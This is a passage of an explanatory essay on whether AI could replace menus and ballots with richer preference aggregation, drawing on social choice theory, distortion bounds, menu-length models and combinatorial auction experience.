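# Whether AI can enable preference aggregation richer than menus and ballots

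## What menus and ballots do, and the case for replacing them

Preference aggregation means combining what several people want into one outcome, or set of outcomes, for the group. Elections do this, as do committees awarding a grant and friends choosing a film. In large groups, organisers usually fix a short list of options and have everyone pick from it or rank it. A restaurant menu is also a short list, though each diner chooses only for himself. Such lists are easy to run, but they leave out most of what people could say about their wishes. Several writers have proposed using AI to replace them.

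Bruce Schneier, a public-interest technologist, presents a popular version of the proposal in *AI Could Improve Your Life by Removing Bottlenecks between What You Want* (2023), and shares the credit with the AI researcher Tantum Collins. He first compares eating at a friend's house with eating at a restaurant. A guest at a friend's house can talk with the cook for as long as they both like, and get a meal that fits his tastes, the cook's skill and the food in the house. An ordinary restaurant kitchen cannot work that way, so the diner chooses from a few dozen standard dishes and can perhaps ask for a small change to one. Schneier thinks elections have the same problem. A citizen has views on many issues, cares about some more than others and would trade some away, but on election day she can choose only between two candidates or parties, or four or five at best.

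Schneier and Collins call this a "lossy bottleneck". "Lossy" is a term from information theory for a channel that loses part of what goes into it. The diner has detailed wishes and the cook could make a wide range of meals, but the diner says only "the fish, please", so the cook can't tell whether he loves fish or merely dislikes the rest of the menu. In politics the loss also causes trouble later, because officials have to infer from the votes what voters meant, as Tantum Collins points out in *Democracy on Mars*. By his count in *Democracy on Mars 2*, a typical voter supplies less than one bit of information a year.

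Menus and ballots survive for good reasons. Six friends can plan a trip by talking, but Collins, in *Democracy on Mars 3*, concedes that conversation has rarely worked for more than a few dozen people, while ballots scale to millions and give each voter an equal vote that anyone can count. Lists also suit people who have little time. Learning about policy is slow, and voters have no selfish reason to do it because one vote almost never changes an election. Political scientists call this rational ignorance, and *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026), a paper on AI voting advisers, links it to voters' difficulty in finding the party closest to their views. (Collins replies that a short answer can be harder to give than a long one, since a conscientious voter has to weigh every issue and then reduce them all to a single mark.) Besides communicating what diners want, a restaurant menu helps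 the kitchen plan. Readers commenting on the blog version of Schneier's *AI and Lossy Bottlenecks* objected that kitchens buy in bulk and prepare each station before service, which requires knowing roughly what people will order.

### What Schneier and Collins propose

Schneier proposes that AI systems keep equally detailed records of what each person wants and of what producers can make and at what cost, then match the two. A restaurant kitchen would start on a guest's meal before she sat down. An employer would look at coursework and teachers' comments instead of a diploma, and a robotic production line would make clothes to measurements taken from photographs. He cites music streaming as an early case, because listeners who once had a handful of radio stations now get recommendations based on their own listening histories.

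For politics, he imagines a device, perhaps a future phone, that knows its owner's views and "continually votes in your name" on many issues. Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders took this further in *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (AI Frontiers, 2025). Ballot questions would no longer need to be yes-or-no, and the proxy would consult its owner when it could not predict her answer. In the most radical version, millions of proxies would debate and vote in a single legislature. Researchers have so far tested only parts of this. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), for example, found that AI models can predict a citizen's policy choices better than party lines do.

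The proposers have many reservations themselves. Schneier worries about the privacy of such intimate data, insists that people must keep deliberating, and sees no clear path from today's representative democracies to the system he describes. In 2023 he called the idea science fiction. By 2025 he and Sanders thought a voting proxy was fast becoming technically feasible, but they also worried that it might get its owner's preferences wrong, favour the views of the company that built it, or be hacked, and that citizens who relied on it might lose the habit of governing themselves. Collins is the most guarded of the three. He sets his thought experiment in a new colony on Mars, assumes AI at least as trustworthy as an excellent human research assistant, ignores the power of incumbents, and does not claim that the systems would do more good than harm.

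A deeper objection is that people may not have finished preferences for the device to learn. *AI Has a Democracy Problem*, Eubanks's (2025) review of Schneier and Sanders's book, argues that people form their preferences in the course of governing, so a proxy that votes without consulting its owner skips the part of politics in which opinions form. Revel and Pénigaud, writing on AI tools for finding common ground, also hold that preferences depend on the setting of a decision. They support using such tools for discovery but warn against letting them make binding decisions. Schneier and Sanders grant much of this. The objection is strongest against a device that guesses its owner's preferences without asking her. A system that debates with her about what she wants might help her form a view, but it might also persuade her to adopt a view she would not have reached herself.

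### The terms of the argument

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), a preference is a subjective comparative evaluation, such as Ana's preference for soup over salad. Whether someone prefers a load of wood to a crate of bricks depends on whether she wants to keep warm or build a shelter. Menus and ballots list options like the wood and the bricks, but people often have opinions only about outcomes like keeping warm. In Collins's example, a voter may be angry about inflation but have no view on monetary strategy. Preferences can also be incomplete. A diner who knows she wants the soup doesn't need to rank the other dishes, and she may be unable to compare some pairs of things at all.

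Utility is a number for how much a person values an outcome. Suppose Ana gives soup 10, salad 9 and liver 0, while Ben gives them 10, 1 and 0. They have the same ordinal preferences, which contain only the order, but very different cardinal preferences, which also include how much more they value one dish than another. If the kitchen runs out of soup, salad will satisfy Ana but disappoint Ben.

An aggregation rule, such as majority vote, turns individuals' preferences into a choice or ranking for the group. The choice of rule can decide the result. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman et al., 2024) gives an example with 23 voters and three options. Four voters rank them ABC, four ACB, nine BCA, four CAB and two CBA.

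- The Borda count awards two points for a first place and one for a second. C wins with 25 points, against 24 for B and 20 for A.
- Instant runoff eliminates the option with the fewest first places, which is C, and passes its ballots to the next choice on each. A then beats B by 12 to 11.
- Ranked pairs compares the options two at a time. Majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which goes round in a circle, so the rule drops the narrowest majority (A over B) and B wins.

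Every voter here has given a full ranking, and each option wins under one of the rules.

A mechanism is a rule that turns participants' reports, true or false, into an outcome and sometimes payments. In an auction, the reports are bids, and the outcome is who gets the painting and at what price. The economist Leonid Hurwicz introduced the idea in 1960. In the notation of the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), each participant *i* sends a message *mᵢ* from a set *Mᵢ*, and the rule *h* assigns the outcome *x = h(m₁, …, mₙ)*. An equilibrium is a set of messages, one from each participant, such that nobody could do better by changing only her own. It is an equilibrium, for example, when supporters of a small party all vote for a larger one they like less because each expects the small party to lose however she votes. A language model, such as ChatGPT, is an AI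 system trained on text that can read, write and predict answers in ordinary language.

### What people may say, and what the group can choose

Schneier's essay conflates two restrictions that Hurwicz's definition separates. The message space is everything a procedure lets a participant say, whether that is one tick, a ranking, or a page of free text. The outcome space is everything the procedure can choose, whether that is thirty dishes, two candidates, or any possible law. A two-candidate election restricts both, so they are easy to confuse.

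The sizes of the message space and the outcome space can vary independently. A waiter who listens for an hour and then serves one of thirty dishes has a large message space and a small outcome space. A diner who can say only "feed me" to a chef who cooks anything has a small message space and a large outcome space. The Brexit referendum, which Collins uses to show how little a ballot conveys, was closer to the diner's case. Voters could say only whether to leave the European Union, although Britain could leave in many ways, with very different consequences.

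Menus and ballots have to grow together because each limits how many outcomes a participant can bring about. If everyone else's messages are fixed, a participant with *k* possible messages can bring about at most *k* different outcomes, and never more than the menu contains. Richer messages still have some value when the menu stays the same. A longer ballot cannot elect someone who isn't running, but it could change which of two candidates wins, for instance by showing how strongly people feel. Streaming services mostly offer this smaller gain, since they use a listener's history to choose among existing tracks.

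Collins makes nearly the same distinction between two roles for AI. An AI adviser would talk with a voter at length, help her work out what she wants and recommend how to fill in the ballot, but most of what the conversation revealed would be lost on the ballot. Whoever set the agenda would keep their power. An AI representative would help write the policy itself and could search a far larger space of possible laws. He adds that politicians already learn a good deal from polls, but that polls do not bind them as votes do. What a citizen tells a pollster is therefore not part of an election's message space, however closely the government reads it.

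The usual theory does not cover an open-ended set of outcomes. In *Social choice theory*, List (2013) describes a central question of the field as how a group can choose a winner from a given set of options. Nobody can rank all the laws anyone could write, and Halpern (2025), in *New Paradigms in Social Choice*, considers cases in which people judge only a tiny fraction of the alternatives. One way around this is to let people give input about one kind of thing and use it to choose another, which aggregation rules allow, as Conitzer and colleagues note. For example, residents could describe their journeys to work, and the procedure could return a bus timetable. The proposals use AI to connect what people describe to the outcome.

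### One dish each, one law for everybody

Restaurants and elections also differ in that diners at the same table can each have their own dish, while citizens all live under the same law. Comparing the two tends to hide this difference. Economists make a related distinction between private and public goods. The Nobel Prize's *Popular information* on its 2007 economics award defines a good as private if one person's consumption rules out another's, as with food and clothes, and public if it does not, as with television programmes and uncongested roads.

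To make a private choice for someone, the cook mostly needs to know that person better. A collective choice also involves a conflict between people, which better knowledge does not remove. If Ana wants a speed limit of 30 on their street and Ben wants 60, an AI that understands both of them perfectly still has to choose one limit, and 45 may please neither.

Collective choices also give people a reason to lie. A diner who misreports his tastes gets the wrong dinner, but when neighbours must pay for a shared drain according to how much each says it is worth to them, each gains by sounding indifferent and letting the others pay. The economist Paul Samuelson made this point about public goods in 1954. Letting people describe their preferences in more detail does not by itself solve the problem, because they can give false answers in an interview just as they can on a form, and in more detail.

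An unhappy diner can send the plate back or eat elsewhere. Requiring unanimity would give members of a group the same protection, but it can stop a large group from acting. The Academy's survey reports a theorem that if taking part is voluntary and the decision to start must be unanimous, the chance of funding a public project tends to zero as the group grows. In one example, this happens even though everyone knows that all could gain. The survey also describes how French villages needed unanimity to enclose open fields and drain marshland. English villages didn't, and they made these changes much earlier, which may partly explain why farming productivity grew faster in England between 1600 and 1800. A large group that wants to get things done has to bind some people against their wishes, and it owes them a reason to put up with the result.

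The boundary between private and collective outcomes is not sharp. Diners share a kitchen and applicants compete for the same job, so tailoring the outcome for one person can change what is left for others. Still, laws are the extreme case, and Schneier expects the largest effect in politics.

### The argument as nine premises

Spelled out, the case for replacing menus and ballots rests on these claims:

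1. Lists discard information that matters. A loss does no harm if people would have got the same outcome anyway.
2. Saying more improves outcomes. The procedure has to make good use of the extra detail, and people have to be able to supply it.
3. AI can learn detailed preferences cheaply, from conversation or past behaviour, including where people have not yet made up their minds.
4. AI can compose new options, and people like them better than the ones already on the list.
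5. A model can stand in for a person, on questions that the person has never considered.
6. A group can combine detailed preferences into one decision that it can defend, although reasonable rules disagree.
7. People have reason to report truthfully, even when a false report would cut their costs or bring the result closer to their wishes.
8. Producers and governments can supply the outcome, and run the procedure, for very large numbers of people.
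9. Those affected can accept the result, including the ones who lose.

Different uses depend on different premises. A made-to-order dinner depends mainly on the first four and on supply, since the diner can speak for himself and gains little by lying. A voting adviser leaves the ballot as it is and doesn't require new options. The device that votes for its owner must represent the owner faithfully, and it also faces the problems of combining votes, honest reporting and acceptance. An AI that writes the law on everyone's behalf depends on all nine premises.

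## What is lost when people choose from a list

The first premise is that lists discard information that matters. A ballot that allows N different answers can carry at most log₂ N bits of information, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Mandal, Procaccia and colleagues use this measure to compare kinds of ballot in *Efficient and Thrifty Voting by Any Means Necessary*. With five options, a single tick has five possible answers and carries at most 2.3 bits. A ranking has 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 possible answers, or 6.9 bits. A score from 0 to 10 for each option has 11⁵ = 161,051, or 17.3 bits. The gap widens with longer lists. On a menu of thirty dishes, a tick carries at most 4.9 bits and a full ranking almost 108.

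These figures are upper limits, because a predictable vote provides less information. Counters learn almost nothing new from the ballot of someone who has backed the same party for forty years.

The amount of information people convey is different from its value to them. A diner who talks to the cook for an hour and then gets the fish has sent thousands of bits, but could have had the same fish by pointing at it on a menu. Yet one missing bit can do great harm if it would have told the cook that a diner is allergic to shellfish rather than merely dislikes it. To decide whether a list does damage, we need to look at the outcomes people get and measure how bad they are.

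### The Ostrogorski paradox

A puzzle about party politics shows how a ballot that records only a choice of party can go wrong. Two parties, X and Y, take opposite positions on three issues. Each of five voters backs the party she agrees with on most of the issues.

| Voter | Issue 1 | Issue 2 | Issue 3 | Votes for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X | X | Y | X |
| 2 | X | Y | X | X |
| 3 | Y | X | X | X |
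| 4 | Y | Y | Y | Y |
| 5 | Y | Y | Y | Y |

In the Ostrogorski paradox, party X wins an election 3 to 2, but on each issue three of the five voters side with party Y. The political scientists Douglas Rae and Hans Daudt presented the paradox in 1976. Kelly (1989) recounts in *The Ostrogorski Paradox* that they named it after Moisei Ostrogorski, who had argued that combining issues in a single contest causes all kinds of trouble. His 1902 treatise favoured procedures closer to direct democracy, according to *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (2014).

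Voting on each issue separately can also produce a result that a majority dislikes. In this example it produces Y's whole platform, but voters 1, 2 and 3 each disagree with Y on two of the three issues, so they would reject that platform in a vote against its opposite. *Condorcet Winners and Anscombe's Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting* (Baharav, Constantinescu and Wattenhofer, 2025) uses the same five voters to make this point. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe described this version, also in 1976. Kelly proved that whenever the paradox occurs with three issues, each of the eight possible packages loses to another one. Here, X's platform beats Y's, Y's beats a compromise that follows X on the first two issues only, and the compromise beats X's platform.

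Voting on each issue separately can also produce a package that nobody chose, as Brams, Kilgour and Zwicker point out. If three voters want (Y, Y, X), (Y, X, Y) and (X, Y, Y), Y wins each vote by two to one and the result is (Y, Y, Y).

Neither kind of ballot records how much each voter cares about each issue. If all three issues matter equally to everyone, Y's platform is better, because it matches the voters' views in 9 cases out of 15 and X's matches them in 6. But suppose voters 1, 2 and 3 give 45% of their concern to each of the two issues on which they side with X, and 10% to the third. X's platform then scores 3 × 0.9 = 2.7. Y's scores 3 × 0.1 from these voters and 2 from the others, or 2.3, so the party vote picked the better platform. Voters commonly differ in which issues they care about. Baharav and colleagues cite a 2023 Pew survey in which Americans of different parties disagreed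 widely about which issues were important.

The paradox is weak evidence about real elections. Kelly simulated 100,000 random electorates of each size and found it in 1.5% of those with five voters and three issues, and in 3.6% of those with 21 voters and three issues. With 21 voters and seven issues, the share fell to 0.65%. In *On the Probability of the Ostrogorski Paradox*, Gehrlein and Merlin (2021) calculate that the probability of the strict form stays below 2% for large electorates with three issues. With four issues it is nearly zero, even under an assumption that exaggerates it, and they doubt that anyone will ever observe a case in a large real vote. *Computing the Best Policy That Survives a Vote* (2023) explains that two conditions rule out the reversal. One is that the majorities on the issues average at least three-quarters, and the other is that any two voters disagree on fewer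 than about 41% of the issues. The example meets neither condition, because its majorities average 60% and voters 1 and 2 disagree on two issues out of three.

A milder version of this problem arises without such a coincidence whenever a party wins office with one unpopular policy in its programme. The ballot gives the party's supporters no way to object to that policy.

### Distortion

In 2006 the computer scientists Ariel Procaccia and Jeffrey Rosenschein proposed a measure of the harm, which they called distortion. Add up every voter's utility for each option. Divide the total for the best option by the total for the option that the voting rule picks. The rule's distortion is the largest value this ratio can reach, over all the utilities that voters might have:

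distortion(f) = max [ W(best option) / W(option that f picks) ],

where W is the total utility. A distortion of 1 would mean that the rule always finds the best option. Because a ranking contains no information about the scale of a person's utilities, researchers usually assume that each voter's add up to 1, which Mandal and colleagues compare to "one voter, one vote". Not everyone accepts that utilities can be compared between people in this way, and Gonczarowski and Segev (2024), in *Quantifying Inefficiency*, build a measure that does without the assumption.

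Suppose 100 voters choose between A and B. Of these, 51 value A at 0.51 and B at 0.49, so they hardly care which wins. The other 49 value B at 1 and A at 0. A wins 51 to 49, but its total utility is 51 × 0.51 = 26.0, while B's is 51 × 0.49 + 49 = 74.0, which is 2.8 times as much. A's supporters gain about one unit in total from its win, while B's supporters lose 49. Asking for rankings would not change the result, because with two options a ranking contains the same information as a vote. *Distortion in Social Choice Problems* (Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, 2021) gives the limiting case, in which half the voters are indifferent, the other half value B at 1 and A at 0, and the ratio is 3.

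More options make the worst case much worse. With *m* options and *n* voters, the plurality winner (the option with the most ticks) has at least *n/m* supporters. Each supporter's utilities add up to 1, so she values her favourite at 1/*m* or more. The winner's total utility is therefore at least *n/m²*. No option can total more than *n*, so the distortion is at most *m²*, or 25 with five options.

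Collecting full rankings improves on plurality by at most a constant factor if the voting rule doesn't use chance. Anshelevich and colleagues report that the distortion of every such rule grows at least as fast as *m²*. The rule has to pick a winner, whose supporters may be nearly indifferent while everyone else cares a great deal about another option that the rankings gave no reason to single out.

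Some ranking rules do worse than ticking one option. The Borda count, for example, has no upper limit on its distortion. Suppose half the voters rank four options A, B, D, C and the other half rank them C, B, D, A. With three points for first place, two for second and one for third, B wins with an average of 2 points per voter, against 1.5 for A and C. If each voter cares only about her favourite, B's total utility is zero.

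Rules that use a lottery do far better. One such rule picks an option at random half the time. Otherwise, it picks each option with probability proportional to its score, which adds 1 for each voter who ranks it first, 1/2 for each who ranks it second, 1/3 for each who ranks it third, and so on. Because every serious contender has some chance of winning, no single set of utilities can make the rule wrong every time. The distortion of the best lotteries grows as √*m*. Ignoring constant factors, that is about 10 with 100 options, compared with about 10,000 for the best rule without chance. *Best of Both Distortion Worlds* (2023) reports that the distortion of a lottery using only each voter's top *t* options grows as the larger of *m/t* and √*m*, so with 100 options, each voter's top ten are roughly as good as the full ranking.

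### One useful bit

The kind of information a ballot collects can matter more than the amount. With 100 options, a tick takes 6.6 bits and a full ranking takes 525, yet without a lottery the extra 518 bits don't improve the order of the worst-case distortion, which is *m²* for *m* options. Mandal and colleagues found that adding one well-chosen bit to the tick reduces it to the order of *m√m*, or from about 10,000 to about 1,000 for 100 options. The voter ticks her favourite and also says whether she values it above a set threshold, which for 100 options is a tenth of her total utility. If voters give rough scores for every option, the distortion stays below a constant however many options there are, and such a ballot takes fewer bits than a full ranking.

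Mandal, Shah and Woodruff later showed in *Optimal Communication-Distortion Tradeoff in Voting* that, up to logarithmic factors, the minimum needed for a distortion of *d* is *m/d* bits from each voter, or *m/d³* if the organisers choose the question at random. *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting* (2022) shows that asking roughly log² *m* questions about strength of preference is also enough to keep the distortion constant.

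In a large electorate, one tick per voter can be enough to show which option has the higher total utility, if people use the tick differently. Suppose the 100 voters in the earlier example each chose at random in proportion to their utilities. The 51 lukewarm supporters of A would tick A with probability 0.51 and B with probability 0.49. On average, A would get 26 votes and B 74, the same as their total utilities. Nobody runs elections like this, and a voter who wanted to win would not vote this way. Ordinary ballots lose this information because a tick means "I prefer A" whether the voter prefers it slightly or strongly.

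Voters' mistakes can have a similar effect. If people who barely prefer A sometimes vote for B by accident, the closeness of the vote reveals something about how strongly they feel. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) finds that in this case the Borda count gets the same guarantee as the Copeland rule, which elects the option that wins the most head-to-head contests. Borda does very badly in the worst case above, but plurality does badly even when voters make these mistakes.

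### When preferences have a pattern

All these worst cases allow voters to have almost any utilities, but real preferences are more orderly. When a town chooses where to put a library, for example, residents mostly prefer the nearer site. The metric model assumes that all choices work this way. It treats voters and options as points in a space, such as a map or a political spectrum, and measures how bad an option is for a voter by her distance from it. Distortion is then the average distance to the chosen option divided by the average distance to the best one.

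Rankings help a great deal here. Plurality has a distortion of 2*m* − 1, according to *Deterministic Metric Distortion of Top-2 Voting* (2026), which is 9 with five sites and 199 with a hundred. The Copeland rule has a distortion of 5 however many sites there are, and the best rules that don't use chance have a distortion of 3. One of these, Plurality Veto, starts each option with as many points as it has first places. Voters then take points away from whichever option they like least among those that still have any.

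No rule can guarantee a ratio below 3 without a lottery. Suppose two sites are a kilometre apart and the town's votes split evenly between them. If the rule picks the first site, its supporters may live exactly halfway between the two while everyone else lives next door to the second. The average walk is then 750 metres, when it could have been 250. The same could happen in reverse if the rule picks the second site.

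Lotteries lower the figure, and researchers have recently come close to finding the limit. A record of 2.753 stood for more than three years, until two researchers independently reached 2.5 in 2026. *Improving Randomized Metric Distortion to 2.1441* (Shah, 2026) lowered it to that figure, and *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion* (Cai, Frank and colleagues, 2026), which took the main ideas of its analysis from OpenAI's models, lowered it to 2.1248. An earlier proof shows that no rule can do better than about 2.1126, so hardly any room for improvement remains. Even under these orderly assumptions, a group that collects only rankings has to risk an outcome whose total distance from the voters is more than twice the minimum possible.

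A lottery can also make up for a very short ballot. If each voter ticks one favourite and a randomly drawn voter's choice wins, the distortion is just under 3. *Communication, Distortion, and Randomness in Metric Voting* (2019) proves that without randomness, when each voter sends *b* bits about *m* options in a single round, the distortion is at least (2*m* − 4)/*b* − 1, however the ballot is designed. With 100 options and 7 bits, that is 27. But lotteries may give some chance to candidates whom most voters find unacceptable, and they are hard to explain and audit, as Seddighin and Seddighin (2026) note in *Beating Metric Distortion 3 by Randomizing over Two Candidates*. They prove that a lottery between two candidates can beat 3, though in general only by a minute amount. No such lottery can guarantee better than 7/3.

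Distortion bounds that grow with the number of options, *m*, are a poor fit for the proposals in this debate. If AI can compose new laws or dishes, *m* is practically unlimited and a bound of *m²* guarantees nothing. Linear social choice avoids this problem by counting features instead of options. *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (Ge, Kehne and Vorobeychik, 2026) is the first study of distortion in this setting. Each option has a score on each of *d* features, each voter gives the features weights, and her utility from an option is the weighted sum of its scores. For example, a bus plan might score 0.5 for frequency, 0.3 for low fares and 0.2 for reach. A resident whose weights are 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1 gets a utility of 0.10 + 0.21 + 0.02 = 0.33 from it.

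The best lottery then has a distortion that grows as √*d*, regardless of the number of options. Without a lottery, the best possible distortion is between *d²* and *d³*. Ge and colleagues reach *d³* with a rule that first picks the option that scores highest on each feature, which leaves at most *d* finalists, and then holds a plurality vote among them. Under ordinary plurality, by contrast, distortion can keep rising with the number of options and voters. The new rule requires that someone has already scored every option on every feature.

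Ge and colleagues also tested the rules on film ratings and on a survey in which 100 people rated five statements about abortion. They calculated the worst distortion that any utilities consistent with the rankings in the data could produce. To their surprise, it fell as they used more features, although the theoretical minimum rises. They conclude that using rankings in place of utilities matters less in practice as descriptions of the options get richer. Two small datasets can't establish that in general, but the result is a reason not to read the theoretical bounds as forecasts. Plurality can produce a distortion of 25 in a five-way vote in the worst case, but in most votes the distortion will be far lower.

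### Why menus are short

A restaurant menu causes a different kind of loss, because each diner chooses only for herself. Her loss is the gap between the meal she would most like and the closest dish on the menu. A simple model shows how long the menu should be.

Suppose that tastes differ in one respect only, such as how spicy people like their food, and that diners are spread evenly along a line from 0 to 1. A restaurant with *k* dishes does best to space them evenly, so that each one serves a stretch of length 1/*k* and sits in the middle of it. The worst-served diner is 1/(2*k*) from her dish, and the average diner is 1/(4*k*) away. Let *t* be the cost of mismatch per unit of distance, added up over all diners, and let *F* be the fixed cost of offering one more dish. The total cost is

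*t*/(4*k*) + *kF*.

As the menu grows, the first part falls and the second rises. The total is lowest when adding a dish reduces mismatch by as much as the dish costs, which happens when *t*/(4*k²*) = *F*. This gives *k* = ½√(*t/F*).

With *t* = 100 and *F* = 1, the best menu has 5 dishes, and mismatch and variety cost 5 each. If *F* falls to 0.01, the best menu has 50 dishes and the total cost drops from 10 to 1. Because of the square root, a hundredfold fall in *F* makes the menu only ten times as long. Popular restaurants can afford longer menus too, but quadrupling the number of diners quadruples *t* and so only doubles the number of dishes.

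In this model the restaurant knows exactly how tastes are distributed, and every diner knows her own. The menu still has only five dishes because variety is costly to supply. Schneier blames both limited communication and the limits of the kitchen, but an AI that only improves communication will leave the menu as it is.

Better knowledge helps when diners can't tell which dish suits them. A diner who picks one of the five dishes at random is on average 0.33 from her ideal, compared with 0.05 if she picks the closest dish. At *t* = 100, the cost of mismatch is then 33 instead of 5. Good advice on a fixed menu could therefore be worth up to 28, more than the saving of 9 from making variety a hundred times cheaper. Real diners know a good deal about what they like, so they gain less from advice. For a long and unfamiliar list, such as a catalogue of songs, advice may still be most of what AI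 has to offer.

Placing tastes on a single line also understates how many dishes a menu needs. If diners differ in two independent respects, halving the average mismatch takes about four times as many dishes, and if they differ in three, about eight times as many. Lists fit people badly when tastes vary in many ways at once, and made-to-order supply would be most valuable in those cases if it were cheap.

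Restaurants can already offer variety without much extra work. A reader commenting on Schneier's blog described restaurants that cook proteins, starches, vegetables and sauces separately and combine them on the plate, producing about sixty "different" dishes with little difficulty. Four proteins, three starches and five sauces, for example, make sixty combinations from twelve preparations. Another reader listed difficulties that remain however well the cooks know their guests: several stations may contribute to one dish, everything for a table has to be ready at the same moment, and nobody has time to read a new recipe during a busy service.

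### What standard lists are good for

Lists have merits besides being easy to supply. The most basic is that everyone answers the same question. If 51 people tick A, they have all supported the same thing, and the organisers can add them up. If 51 people write that they want "better buses", someone has to decide whether those who mean lower fares agree with those who mean later buses. A common list also helps the people choosing. Diners with a menu, for example, can compare prices, read reviews of a dish and complain if the kitchen sends out something else.

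Ticks give everyone equal weight automatically. On a 0 to 10 scale, a voter who gives her favourite 10 and the rest 0 has more influence than one who stays between 4 and 6, even if they feel the same. Organisers can rescale the scores, but they then have to choose and defend a method.

Counting ticks for five options takes five piles of paper, and each village can report its own totals for someone else to add up and check. Ranking the same options can require up to 120 piles. Questions about whole packages of policies can be too hard even for computers. Baharav and colleagues proved that, when there are many yes-or-no issues, deciding whether any package would survive a vote against every other is co-NP-hard, which means no known method can do it quickly in every case. Ticks also make it easier to keep ballots secret, since a detailed statement of someone's views may identify them.

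Short lists also save effort. If a person ranks options by comparing two at a time, each comparison yields at most one bit, so ranking five options can take seven comparisons and ranking thirty dishes can take at least 108. Few diners would make that many comparisons to choose a meal. Putting a value on each option is harder than comparing them. Anshelevich and colleagues say this is the main reason researchers ask people for rankings, and that people may not know the values themselves.

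Finally, people sometimes benefit from what a coarse summary leaves out. A diploma, for example, shows that a student passed but omits the essays she failed. One of Schneier's readers objected to letting employers study applicants' coursework, because people can't change or leave old mistakes behind if everyone can always see them in detail.

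## What is gained by letting people say more

The second premise is that saying more improves outcomes, which it can do only if the procedure responds to what people add. If a council invited residents to write ten pages each about a new bus route and then only counted the letters for and against, the ten pages would have the same effect as a tick on a ballot. Economists and computer scientists studied the effects of richer messages in auctions long before language models existed, partly because gains and losses in auctions can be measured in money.

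### Measuring expressiveness

The number of questions on a form is a poor measure of how much people can say, because one number can contain the answers to many questions. A bidder who values one painting at 37 and another at 52 could interleave the digits and submit 3572. If the auctioneer knew how to decode the bids, a form with one box could collect as much information as a form with two hundred.

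In *A Theory of Expressiveness in Mechanisms*, Benisch, Sadeh and Sandholm (2008) measure expressiveness by the outcomes a participant can bring about. She usually doesn't know what the others want, and the same message from her may lead to different outcomes depending on their preferences. A message's impact vector lists the outcome for each combination of preferences the others might have. Her maximum impact dimension is the largest number of different impact vectors she can choose from.

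Suppose Ana and Ben are cooking one dish to share, and the rule is that they make soup unless both of them tick salad.

| Ana's message | Outcome if Ben wants soup | Outcome if Ben wants salad |
|---|---|---|
| Soup | Soup | Soup |
| Salad | Soup | Salad |

Two dishes and two possibilities for Ben give four conceivable impact vectors. Ana can choose only the two in the table, so her maximum impact dimension is 2. A third message, "salad, whatever Ben wants", would produce salad in both columns and raise her maximum to 3.

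To see what the third message is worth, suppose Ben gets 5 from the dish he wants, and Ana is equally likely to get 8 from soup, 8 from salad, or only 1 from salad. Each gets 0 from the other dish. The highest possible total utility averages 8.83. With two messages they can reach at most 8.33, because an Ana who loves salad can't get it when Ben wants soup, which lowers the total by 3 in one case out of six. With the third message they can reach 8.83. The fourth impact vector could never raise the total, because it always gives Ben the dish he doesn't want.

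### A theorem about the best case

Benisch and colleagues generalise this calculation to an upper bound on efficiency, which here means total utility. Write *t* for a combination of everyone's preferences, *P(t)* for its probability, *h* for the strategies that turn preferences into messages, *f* for the rule that turns messages into an outcome, and *W* for total utility. The bound is

E⁺ = max over *h* of Σ *P(t)* · *W(t, f(h(t)))*.

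Benisch and colleagues analyze an upper bound on how efficient a mechanism's outcomes can be. The bound assumes that everyone chooses messages for the good of the group, so no equilibrium can exceed it. They prove that if designers pick the best possible rule at each level of expressiveness, the bound rises strictly with every increase in expressiveness until it reaches full efficiency.

They also prove that for some distributions of preferences, a tiny increase in expressiveness raises the bound by an arbitrarily large amount. For example, a kitchen might have two dishes, one containing nuts and the other shellfish, and a guest who is allergic to one of them but has no way to tell the kitchen which. Whichever dish the kitchen serves might harm her. Letting her send one extra bit of information prevents this, and the gain is as large as the harm would have been.

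But the theorem is about the best equilibrium a procedure could have, and extra messages can make the actual result worse. In the soup example, if Ana cared only about herself, she would send "salad, whatever Ben wants" even when she only slightly preferred salad. She would gain 1, and Ben would lose 5 whenever he wanted soup. If both of them act selfishly, adding the third message lowers the average total from 8.33 to 8.17, even though it raises the bound from 8.33 to 8.83. Charging Ana 2 for insisting would fix this, because she would then insist only when she loved salad.

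### Auctions for lorries and cardboard

Companies that buy transport and materials in bulk ran the largest early test of richer messages. Suppose it costs a haulier 100 to carry a load one way between Lyon and Paris and drive back empty, but only 120 to carry loads both ways. If he has to bid on each direction separately, he can bid 100 for each and probably be underbid, or bid 60 for each and lose 40 if he wins only one. Economists call this risk the exposure problem. A combinatorial auction lets him bid on the pair, say at 130. If he wins, he makes 10 and the buyer pays 70 less than for two separate bids of 100.

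The computer scientist Tuomas Sandholm founded CombineNet in 2000 to run auctions of this kind. His paper *Expressiveness in Mechanisms and its Relation to Efficiency* reports more than 500 of them, covering over $40 billion of purchases and saving buyers more than $5 billion. Sandholm found plain package bids "much too impoverished" in practice. Suppliers also needed to offer conditional discounts, state limits on what they could deliver, explain what drove their costs and propose alternative versions of a product. Buyers could also add constraints and see how much each one cost them.

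Procter & Gamble, for example, used the system to buy in-store displays. Some suppliers offered cardboard, colorants, printing, transport or installation, others offered finished displays, and others offered combinations. An optimisation program found the cheapest way to meet the company's requirements, and so determined how the displays would be made. In this auction, richer bids also widened the range of possible outcomes, because the company had not listed the possible supply chains in advance. *Changing the Game in Strategic Sourcing at Procter & Gamble* (2006) reports over $3 billion of purchases across the company in two and a half years, with recommended savings of $294.8 million, or 9.6%.

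These figures come from the people who designed and sold the system, and no control group bought the same goods in a simpler auction. Some of the savings may have come from tougher competition, which moves money from suppliers to buyers without making anything more efficient. Sandholm says suppliers also gained, because they could describe their efficiencies and no longer faced exposure problems. The haulier's case shows how that is possible. I put more weight on the fact that large companies kept using the system for billions of dollars of purchases than on the exact percentage.

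### One extra bid for an advertisement

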